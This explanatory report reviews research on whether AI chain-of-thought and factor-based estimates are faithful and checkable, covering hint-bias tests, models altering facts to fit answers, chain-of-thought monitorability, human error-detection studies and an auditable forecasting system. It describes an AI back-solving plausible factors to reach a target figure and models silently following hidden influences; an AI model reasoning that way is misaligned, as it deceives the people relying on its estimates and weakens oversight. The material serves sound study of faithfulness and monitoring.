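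Asking subquestions therefore reduced bias only when the model answered them in separate contexts, and increased it when the model answered them all in one context. A model that has just read "I think the answer is B" can lean towards B in every subanswer, but the suggestion can't sway a subanswer if the model sees only "When was the band Paramore formed?" Some bias remained because the model still saw the suggestion when it chose the subquestions and the final answer, and it could ignore subanswers that didn't fit.

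Subtracting the losses from the original scores gives accuracies of about 65%, 57% and 73% when the model is given a misleading suggestion. The 73% belongs to the method that was least accurate on neutral questions.

The experiment used a single model from 2023, which today's models far surpass, and none of the later studies described here repeats the comparison with a current model. The questions were multiple choice, whereas a numerical estimate can be off by any amount. Nobody tried to audit the reasoning, so the experiment tested accuracy and faithfulness but not how easily people could check the reasoning.

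### When the subquestions are factors

Numerical estimates have an advantage over multiple-choice answers because ordinary code can combine the factors into the final answer. If a spreadsheet multiplies the factors, the model can't produce a final estimate that disregards them. Some forecasting systems compute their results from stated factors this way.

Such an estimate would pass the test with inserted mistakes every time. Change two repairs per bicycle to six, and the total triples. But this reveals nothing about why the AI chose two. An AI aiming at 600,000 can pick any believable values for two of the factors and solve for the third:

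600,000 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 2

So code guarantees that the total follows from the factors, and leaves open whether the factors followed from the total.

Separate contexts address that second problem. The official could open a new conversation for each factor, leave out the manager's remark, the other factors and the purpose of the question, and multiply the answers in a spreadsheet. If the AI gives 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5, the total is 300,000. All three factors were higher when the AI could see the manager's number, but a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next, so a single comparison is weak evidence. If the gap persists over ten conversations of each kind, the remark is probably responsible.

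If the AI has read the manager's remark before it lists the factors, the remark can still bias which ones it chooses. The remark can also bias the wording of a subquestion, for example if the AI asks about repairs "in a city where cycling has become hugely popular". An official who writes the subquestions personally avoids both problems.

Putting subquestions in separate contexts also doesn't correct errors that the model would make in any conversation, such as repeating numbers it learned from the survey of cycling clubs. Nor does it help if the developer has trained the model to favour high numbers on some subject, because the official can hide a target only if it is in the prompt.

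The drawback is lost context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone, then asked them again without fixing them. With factors, the likelier problem is that the model interprets a word differently in two contexts. For example, in one context it might count every bicycle in the city, including the rusty ones, and correctly give 0.4 per person. In another, it might take "bicycles" to mean those that people ride, and answer that 80% of them go to a shop. Both answers are reasonable, but the total is 1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 480,000, which is 60% too high. A model that saw both questions together might have kept to one meaning. The official can prevent this by defining each factor precisely, though that takes more work.

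Staged forecasts are harder to split into separate contexts because each subquestion has to include which earlier stages have succeeded. By the fifth or sixth stage, the subquestion reveals most of the main question.

### Facts that change to fit the answer

The best evidence that models adjust particular facts to suit an answer comes from Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. Without giving models any hints, they asked whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, and separately asked the same question with the two things swapped. If a model answers yes to both, or no to both, its answers contradict each other.

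Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, with the explanation that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also often answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but the explanation it gave was that the comparison means little for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right much more often on one question than on the other and its mistakes matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The rates ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 0.14%. All of these models are now old, and the newer and stronger ones didn't always do better than their predecessors. More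 thinking didn't always help either. With a much larger thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined fewer questions for lack of information and sometimes invented reasons for an answer.

In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed a fact but kept the same kind of argument. For example, it might give a film different release dates in the two answers so that both came out the same. This is very similar to choosing a factor to fit a total. The model could instead be recalling different facts because the questions are worded differently, but Arcuschin and colleagues think this explains only part of the unfaithfulness. In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model cited the same facts but switched arguments. They also found signs inside the models, before the reasoning began, of whether the answer would be yes or no.

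An official can copy this method by asking in one conversation whether the city's shops do more than 450,000 repairs a year, and in another whether they do fewer. Suppose the AI says yes both times, and in both conversations it states that there are 0.5 bicycles per person and that half of them are repaired. If it states two repairs per bicycle in the first conversation and 1.2 in the second, then it adjusted the number of repairs per bicycle.

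The low rates for the best models may not carry over to estimates. A film has one release date, so anyone with a reference book can catch a model that gives two. Nobody knows exactly how often a city's bicycles need repair, so an AI could change that factor substantially without stating anything plainly false. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that unfaithfulness is harder to detect where several answers are defensible. They conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

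### Doubts about the tests

Later work has weakened the case for the tests that interfere with the reasoning. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks in which the output shows which intermediate calculations the model must have done. This let them label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models as faithful or not, and check existing tests against those labels. Most of the tests distinguished faithful from unfaithful chains about as well as guessing would.

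AUROC measures the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen faithful example above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The best test for whole chains of thought had an AUROC of 0.70, and a different test did best on single steps, at 0.59. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that faithfulness labels like these hold only for the tasks that produced them. If so, these results don't show how well the tests would work on numerical estimates.

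A test of faithfulness can rank reasoning in the wrong order. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examined a score based on removing one step at a time and measuring how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. A larger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. Compared with the human labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*, the score had an AUROC of 0.349, clearly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Among correct answers, reasoning that people judged faithful scored 0.230 on average, while reasoning they judged post-hoc scored 0.405.

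Angdembay and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has solved a problem can solve it again when a step is removed, so its answer hardly changes. A model that has built its reasoning around a given answer has nothing else to support that answer. They acknowledge that the correctness of the answers may have influenced the annotators, but the score also went in the wrong direction on a separate set of examples that needed no annotators.

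The fitted bicycle estimate is an extreme case, because removing any factor changes the total. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' result on inserted mistakes is harder to interpret for the same reason. The rise from 9.6% to 33.6% shows that the answers depended more on the written steps, which is useful to someone who wants to correct a step and see the answer change, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the steps before settling on the answer. Their result on bias is more reliable, because they added the suggestion themselves and could measure how many answers it made wrong.

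The difficulty with hint tests is deciding whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers and concluded that a single acknowledgment rate, such as the 39% found for DeepSeek-R1, isn't an objective property of the model.

Written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still be partly faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer through the written reasoning. This fits the bicycle estimate, where the manager's remark raised the factors that were multiplied to get 600,000. The list shows the multiplication accurately but doesn't fully explain where the numbers came from.

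Someone who reads every step may still find nothing wrong. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, a small model got an algebra-style word problem wrong. Given a hint, it wrote a clean derivation of the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint. The hinted answer was correct, so there was no error to find. The model may not have needed the hint, because it solved 59% of such questions when the researchers asked them again without one.

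### Predicting the AI's next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation is informative, instead of looking for failures. If a model's stated reasons are its real ones, they should help an observer predict what it will do in a similar case.

They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short profiles of people and asked, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

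(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has closed a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across the 18 models, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This is a reason for the official to get the factors from the same AI that gave the estimate.

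But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Most of the misleading explanations had less to do with sex or race than with features such as education and occupation, which suggests that the models often have difficulty describing how they weigh things.

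The official could run a similar check by asking about a second city that has half as many bicycles per person but is otherwise the same. The total should halve, but an AI that was aiming at a familiar number might raise its estimate of repairs per bicycle to stay near that number. Mayne and colleagues used AI models as predictors, though, and people might learn more or less from the same explanations.

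An AI can also keep citing a factor that no longer determines its answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* applied this measure to small models before and after training them to reason more briefly. Before training, one model diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels. Afterward, it still cited raised glucose as the main risk, but its answers were erratic and its score on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases, mostly because the models became less consistent. Brevity alone wasn't the cause. One model's reasoning became 65% shorter and slightly more faithful, so a short list of factors isn't necessarily a worse guide than a long one.

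### Monitoring and disclosure in late 2026

Many researchers now measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. In a common test from Guan and colleagues (2025), a monitor looks for outside influences on an answer. The score also penalises false alarms, so a monitor can't do well by flagging every answer. In the study of brief reasoning, one influence was a sentence claiming that most of a doctor's colleagues favour a certain diagnosis. The training that reduced faithfulness did not reduce monitorability much, perhaps because a model needs only one sentence to disclose that it followed a colleague's opinion.

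In a November 2026 paper, Li and colleagues show that both success and failure at monitoring a model's reasoning can mislead. In one study, three AI judges assessed a model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, but gave the right verdict only 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. Tests of the model's internals gave some evidence that the stated reasoning affected its answers, so the judges' failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

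In the other study, a monitor correctly judged whether an expert's supposed endorsement had swayed a model in all 22 cases. But a rule that used only the final answers would have done equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether the reasoning was useful.

Li and colleagues want every claim about oversight to list the links it depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. When a spreadsheet computes a bicycle estimate, the link from the factors to the total is supported, because anyone can repeat the multiplication. The link from the model's internal computation to the factors is assumed unless someone has tested it, for example by asking for the factors separately. A further link is the official's ability to spot a bad factor, which only a test with people can support.

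In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about monitoring their models' chains of thought. All three report how much reading the chain of thought helps a monitor, but none reports a full set of faithfulness tests and each uses its own methods, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. Davies and Bearman recommend several kinds of test because no single one detects every kind of unfaithful reasoning.

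OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" from earlier models and could do far more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning may also be able to choose factors to produce a figure it has already settled on, without leaving any trace.

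Separate contexts are less exposed to this trend because they work by withholding information and don't require anyone to read the model's reasoning. A model that has never seen the manager's 600,000 can't adjust a factor to match it, even silently. The official has to make sure the model hasn't seen the number, since an AI agent that remembers earlier conversations or can search the office's email might come across it.

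## How well people find errors in six formats of AI reasoning

An official who keeps the manager's number from the AI still has to judge whether the AI's factors are right. In one of the closest tests of this skill, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people checked the same AI answers in six formats. They were best at finding the faulty step in an ordinary chain of thought, and did worse with some formats that had more structure. But the numbers are small, and another experiment found that structure helped.

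### One problem in three formats

Lim and colleagues used school arithmetic problems, factual questions that require combining several facts, and logic puzzles. GPT-5, a model from 2025, answered each question in all six formats. The examples that follow show roughly how three of the formats would treat this invented arithmetic problem: A shop has 3 mechanics, who each repair 4 bicycles a day, 5 days a week. A quarter of the repairs are punctures. How many other repairs does the shop do in a week?

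- Ordinary chain of thought: The mechanics repair 3 × 4 = 12 bicycles a day. Over five days that makes 12 × 5 = 60. A quarter of these are punctures, which is 15. That leaves 60 − 15 = 45.
- Plan and execution: First find the repairs per day, then the repairs per week, then subtract the punctures. Carrying out the plan: 3 × 4 = 12 a day, 12 × 5 = 60 a week, 60 ÷ 4 = 15 punctures, 60 − 15 = 45.
- Subproblems: How many repairs does the shop do in a day? 3 × 4 = 12. How many in a week? 12 × 5 = 60. How many of those are punctures? 60 ÷ 4 = 15. How many are not? 60 − 15 = 45.

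The list of subproblems looks most like an AI's list of factors, because each number comes with the question it answers. But all three versions contain the same four calculations, and the ordinary chain of thought also goes step by step. Comparing them shows which kind of breakdown is easier to check, but gives little evidence about whether a breakdown is easier to check than a single figure.

The other formats were a direct answer, a set of separate chains of thought with a majority vote, and a solution that fills in a general template.

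Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format. They planted one error in each of 42 versions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. In the bicycle shop example, "a third of these are punctures" would be a wrong premise, which a reader could catch by looking back at the problem. But an official who reads an estimate that half of a city's bicycles go to a shop each year has no text to check that number against.

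Each participant checked one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some versions had an error. For each version, the participant chose the faulty step, "no error" or "I cannot determine".

| Format | False alarms on correct versions | Errors noticed | Right step, among people who named one | Right step, among all flawed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 58% |
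| Ordinary chain of thought | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% |
| Several chains and a vote | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% |
| Plan and execution | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% |
| Subproblems | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% |
| Template | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% |

The false alarm rate is the share of correct versions in which people reported an error or said they couldn't tell whether there was one. Lim and colleagues define localization accuracy as the share who named the right step among people who named any step. That leaves out anyone who missed the error or couldn't place it, so the last column counts those people as failures.

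### Which differences are secure

The difference between the chain of thought and the subproblems could easily be due to chance. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% come from two and five false alarms. If the formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24, Fisher's exact test). Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take about 110 checks of each format, and the experiment had about 25. The localization rates of 95.5% and 90.5% differ by one mistake (p = 0.61). If every flawed version counts, the rates are 88% and 73%, a larger gap but still not a significant one (p = 0.29).

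There is stronger evidence for the chain of thought's advantage over plan and execution. People who named a step were right 21 times out of 22 with the chain of thought and 12 times out of 21 with plan and execution (p = 0.004). The difference remains when every flawed version is included (p = 0.01). The false alarm rates, 2 out of 26 for the chain of thought and 5 out of 26 for plan and execution, don't differ significantly.

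Even the secure result rests on only six flawed versions of each format, because several people judged the same planted error. One or two confusing errors could have produced most of the gap. Answers to a follow-up question about the type of error give some sign of this. None of the 12 people who found the right step in a plan also chose the right type, compared with 10 of 21 for the chain of thought. People clearly had trouble with those six plans, but it is less clear that plans in general are hard to check.

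The mix of questions also differed between formats. Lim and colleagues planted errors in reasoning about factual questions only in the subproblem and template formats, so every chain of thought about a factual question was correct. Factual questions therefore count for more in the false alarm rate for chains of thought than in the rate for subproblems. If people raise fewer false alarms on factual questions, this difference makes the chain of thought look better than it is.

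People noticed between 92% and 96% of the errors in each format, including 25 of the 26 in direct answers. Visible reasoning apparently didn't help them notice that something was wrong, though an ordinary chain of thought did help them locate the error. But unlike the official, someone who had just read a correct version of the shop problem would know that the answer was 45 and could reject any later version that ended in 40. The direct answers also contained steps for people to choose from, so they weren't quite bare figures.

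The participants came from classes at one American university and needed only to be adults who could read English comfortably. The versions they checked averaged about four steps, which is similar to a short list of factors but far shorter than the reasoning many models produce. For comparison, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, collected 13 longer chains of thought with 2,030 sentences in total, or about 156 each. The errors in the six-format experiment were isolated slips that contradicted something on the page, and nobody was trying to mislead the participants. Someone carefully biasing an estimate would keep every factor believable.

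### What people thought had helped

When asked which format was most helpful for evaluating AI answers, 13 people chose plan and execution, 11 chose the chain of thought and 11 chose the subproblems. This overall vote is too close to support Lim and colleagues' claim that people preferred formats with more structure even though the chain of thought worked better for them.

When Lim and colleagues asked which format made wrong steps easiest to detect, 16 people chose the chain of thought, nine the subproblems and six the plan, which roughly matched their performance. But when asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose the plan, 15 the subproblems and only four the chain of thought, even though people found the faulty step in only half of the flawed plans.

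Participants also said whether they would verify the reasoning before making a real decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (would not). The direct answer averaged 1.84 and the other formats between 2.30 and 2.64. Lim and colleagues don't test this difference, but it suggests that seeing any reasoning makes people feel less need to check the answer elsewhere. If so, asking for factors could make an official less likely to check an estimate, which would be a drawback if the factors don't expose the error.

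People also disagreed about which step mattered most to the answer. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.30 for the chain of thought, 0.26 for the plan and 0.19 for the subproblems. An official with limited time needs to know which factor deserves the most attention, and a list of factors may not make that obvious.

### Graphs and code that helped

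Structure did help in a larger experiment. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. The first was plain step-by-step text. The second divided the text into steps the student could move through one at a time. The third showed the solution as lines of simplified computer code, and the fourth as a graph in which lines connected each number to the numbers it came from. The last three formats, which were interactive, also summarised the problem and used one colour for each quantity throughout.

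| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column of results is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student checked were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. The interactive formats might therefore have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling wrong solutions from correct ones, and one correct solution per student is too few to measure false alarms well.

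Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because general suspicion doesn't reveal where an error is. Students with any of the interactive formats did better at this than those with plain text, and the difference was largest for the graph (p < 0.001). Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats, nor did time between any two formats. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time. Three different measures would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of these figures are probably misprints. The separate comparisons between formats do differ, and they support the main finding.

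The two experiments probably got different results because they added different kinds of structure. Zhou and colleagues used the same solution in every format and changed how students could navigate it. The colours let a student match a number in the solution to the same number in the problem, and the graph showed which earlier results each number depended on. Both features make a step quicker to check. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write a new text for each format. A plan adds sentences about what the solution will do, which gives the reader more to read without making any calculation easier to verify.

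The ordinary formats also differed. Lim and colleagues displayed every format, including chain of thought, as separate steps that people could select, while the plain text in the other experiment came in paragraphs. Perhaps dividing reasoning into steps brings most of the benefit, and further structure helps only if it connects a step to something the reader can check it against. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Zhou and colleagues also introduced the colours, summaries and other features together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

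If the explanation is right, the official would gain little by asking the AI to write a plan before the four bicycle factors. Asking it to link each factor to its source table or survey would be more useful. A graph could also show that the repaired share and the repairs per bicycle both came from the survey of cycling clubs, which can be easy to miss in a plain list.

Chen and colleagues built such a graph for much longer reasoning, with software that marks suspected errors and shows which later steps depend on them. In one trial, a mathematics student used it to trace a wrong answer through a chain of 97 steps to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. The 16 people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people located them in plain text. People's confidence in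 plans shows why a good rating can't replace that comparison.

### Accepting flawed reasoning

In both of the main experiments, people knew to look for errors. Other studies tested whether flawed reasoning makes people less willing to accept an answer. In one, *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each read an AI's answers to six factual questions. Half of the answers came with sound reasoning and half with reasoning that contained a planted flaw. For example, the AI correctly said that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its reasoning began by placing Miami in California.

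People accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Accepting an answer despite flawed reasoning can be reasonable, because the answer may still be right, and anyone who knows where Miami is should accept this one. It is more worrying that people accepted 96% of answers when the AI added a sentence saying it was confident in its reasoning, but 84% when it said it was unsure. That 12-point difference is larger than the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning, even though the added sentence gave no evidence about the question.

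Participants told Sun and colleagues that they wanted reasoning in separate steps. One liked seeing the working "because then I could see where the bad information was coming from". This is the usual argument for asking an AI to break an estimate into factors, but the experiment didn't compare stepwise reasoning with any other kind, so it shows only that people find the argument appealing.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people noticed different kinds of flaw in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a situation, with the AI's moral judgment and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a contradiction, an invented detail or a missing step.

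| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Left out a step | 39.4% |
| Invented a detail | 66.3% |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% |

As with fault trees and spreadsheets, people were worst at noticing what was missing. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating, so readers who didn't flag them were not always careless. But omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six AI models produced without planted errors, and most of the chains that Park and colleagues examined contained an omission. The official should therefore worry at least as much about what an AI forgets, such as hire bicycles, as about the numbers it gives.

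People again reported an error less often when the reasoning used confident words such as "definitely" (40.5% of cases) than when it used tentative words such as "might" (50.4%). These figures seem to include the sound reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less willing to object in general without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. An AI could still use confident wording to protect a tilted factor. People may be less likely to question "each bicycle clearly needs about two repairs" than "each bicycle needs perhaps two repairs", though the number is the same.

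People who missed a flaw trusted the AI about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who reported the flaw trusted it less (1.99). Noticing the flaw may have lowered their trust, or people who disliked the AI's verdict may have read its reasoning more critically.

Two further studies found that seeing an AI's reasoning can raise people's trust without improving their judgment. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who couldn't verify an AI's answers. Seeing either the AI's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards made them more likely to accept its answers, whether or not these were correct. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten logic problems with an AI's help. Those who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning trusted the AI more than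 those who saw only its answers, but did no better on the problems.

An official who can't look anything up is in the same position as the people in the first of these studies. If the AI's estimate assumes that half of the bicycles go to a shop and the official has no idea whether that is right, the factor can make the total more persuasive without making it easier to check.

### A judgment in fragments

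In *EVALET*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared overall grades for texts with grades broken into pieces, but did not test estimates of quantities. One AI had written short horror stories and advertisements, and another had graded them. Ten people with experience building or studying AI systems looked for faults in both the grading and the texts.

One version showed an overall score for each text with a paragraph of justification, and highlighted the relevant passages. In the other, the grading AI divided the text into fragments, described what each one did and marked it as good or bad. Each person used both versions, on different texts.

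People found an average of 3.4 faults in the grading when the AI graded fragments of the texts and 2.3 when it gave overall scores (p = 0.04). They said the fragments gave them less to read for each judgment and let them compare how the AI had graded similar fragments in different texts. With overall scores, some accepted a perfect score if the summary sounded sensible, and others ignored the AI's grading and read the texts themselves.

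But people who used the fragments found fewer faults in the texts (2.7 compared with 3.6), though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Several said they lost sight of the "bigger picture", such as a story's structure. The grading AI had a similar problem in a separate test. When a user asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, the AI marked several sentences of a harmless answer as harmful, apparently because it judged them out of context.

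The result offers some support for showing the parts of a judgment, at least for finding faults in those parts. But it comes from only ten people, and the texts had no reference list of faults. Kim and colleagues counted whatever participants considered a fault, so a longer list could include more mistaken complaints. The official faces the same trade-off between checking the repairs per bicycle closely and noticing that the whole estimate omits hire bicycles.

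### The search for a direct test

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, came closest to comparing a number alone with the same number shown with its parts. They built a chatbot that analyses records of visits to a website. In their example, it reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchase between filling a cart and checking out. A reader who points at the number sees that the chatbot selected visitors from South Africa on mobile devices, found that 67.3% of them put something in a cart and 36% went on to check out, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

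The 31.3% is a share of all these visitors, including those who never put anything in a cart. The parts let a reader calculate that, among those who did, about 47% (31.3 ÷ 67.3) gave up. A manager who took 31.3% to be the rate among shoppers with items in their carts would seriously underestimate the problem.

In each of two experiments, 90 people rated the accuracy of such claims. Some saw only the claim, some saw the computer code behind it, and some saw the steps in plain language. In the first experiment, every claim was correct, and people who saw the steps rated the claims as more accurate than people who saw only the claim. In the second, some claims contained planted errors, and people who saw the steps rated the wrong claims as less accurate than either of the other groups did. Ideally, a decomposed estimate would have both effects.

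But the numbers were calculated from complete data, so a claim either matched the records or didn't. Law and colleagues didn't ask people to judge uncertain factors, and the errors they planted weren't meant to push a total in a chosen direction.

A targeted but not exhaustive search found no experiment in which people audit an AI's deliberately biased estimate of an unknown quantity, with some seeing only the figure and others seeing its factors. Studies of honest errors can't fill this gap, because a deliberately biased estimate may come with an argument for its factors. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to everyday questions were. AI-written arguments for or against an answer shifted the ratings, even though most people can judge everyday matters without help. People presumably know much less about how often a city's bicycles need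 repair, so an argument for a high number could sway them more.

The missing experiment would be easy to run for some tilts but would need thousands of people for others. Suppose real people were as good as the official in the bicycle example at catching a total that is nearly double the truth. If one factor held the whole tilt, an experiment with about 75 people in each group, each judging one tilted estimate, would have an 80% chance of detecting that checking the factors works better than looking directly at the total. If three factors shared the tilt, the two methods would perform almost equally well, and the experiment would need about 3,400 people in each group. It would need only about 230 in each group if the people who saw the factors used them to rebuild the total.

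## AI forecasts with recorded factors and AI checkers

Some AI forecasters already record a number for every factor they use. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AuditForecast and includes several of its records, so readers can audit real forecasts. Other researchers have tested whether a second AI could do the checking, which would save an official a lot of work.

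### From a base probability to a forecast

A language model that forecasts with the help of web search usually lists points for and against an event and then names a probability. A reader can dispute the points but can't see how they led to the number. AuditForecast has the model work in three stages. First, the model chooses a quantitative method, looks up the inputs and computes a base probability, which is the chance of the event if things take their expected course. Next, it searches for developments that the base probability leaves out. Finally, it gives each development an odds multiplier, which is above 1 if the development makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes the event less likely. A fixed formula combines them:

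final odds = base odds × the product of the odds multipliers

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose the official wants to know whether the council will vote to ban disposable cups this year, and 20% of similar proposals have passed. That base probability gives base odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The mayor's support has a multiplier of 2 and a threatened lawsuit has a multiplier of 0.8. The final odds are 0.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%.

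The formula comes from Bayes' rule, so a multiplier of 2 means that the mayor's support is twice as likely in a year when the council votes for a ban as in a year when it doesn't. Multiplying is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the outcome is fixed.

### Counting the same news twice

Suppose the model also lists "growing momentum on the council", with another multiplier of 2, and its evidence is a set of newspaper articles about the mayor's support. The odds become 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the probability rises from 29% to 44%. Each factor looks reasonable on its own, but together they count the mayor's support twice. Double counting can also involve the base probability. If the one-in-five record came only from proposals that a mayor had supported, the base probability already reflects that support.

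AuditForecast has a check for each problem. The model must explain why the base probability doesn't already account for each factor, and it must merge factors that share a cause. Cao and colleagues removed the second check and looked at the events where it had led the model to merge factors. Without the check, the model kept an average of 2.62 factors instead of 1.12, moved further from the base probability and made less accurate forecasts. Two newer AI models looked for factors with a common cause. Both found a double-counting rate of 12.7% without the check. With it, one found a rate of 5.8% and the other 8.7%. Some double counting is to be expected, since the check is only an instruction to the model.

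One of the published forecasts seems to contain a case. The question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. AuditForecast started from an overnight price of $296.71, assumed the price was as likely to rise as to fall, and took 1.53% as a typical daily movement, which gave a base probability of 24%. It then applied three multipliers: 0.85 for weak overnight trading in stock index futures, 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly failed to stay above $300, and 1.12 for Apple's strong earnings and share buyback. The final forecast was 19%, and the shares closed at or below $300.

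The model's reason for including the futures was that the base probability assumed no direction and so ignored the wider market. But the shares had closed at $297.84 the day before and had fallen about 0.4% by the time the model took its overnight price, an hour after it took the futures prices. So the starting price probably already included the market's fall. Removing the futures factor raises the forecast only to 21%, so the possible mistake hardly matters here. A reader can find it because the record gives the prices, the times and the model's reason for treating the factor as new information.

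Readers can find mistakes in prose too. Another AI system put the same chance at 75%, and the latest share price in its report was six days old. A reader could see this problem but couldn't work out what the forecast would have been with an up-to-date price.

### Are the forecasts more accurate?

Cao and colleagues compared forecasts by their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

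The questions came from Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets, and had answers within a week. These are the scores for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken:

| Forecast | Polymarket, 562 questions | Kalshi, 220 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model with web search and ordinary prose | 0.1342 | 0.1028 |
| The market price at the time | 0.1494 | 0.1060 |
| The model with AuditForecast | 0.1225 | 0.0870 |

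AuditForecast beat both the prose forecasts and the markets. But it changes several things at once, including what the model searches for and whether it does any calculations, so the scores don't show how much the separate factors helped. On 369 questions about whether a price would pass some threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and the multipliers improved the score only to 0.0938. The most direct test of the formula compared it with letting the model weigh the same kind of factors in prose. The formula did better, at 0.0764 against 0.0815, but on only 37 events.

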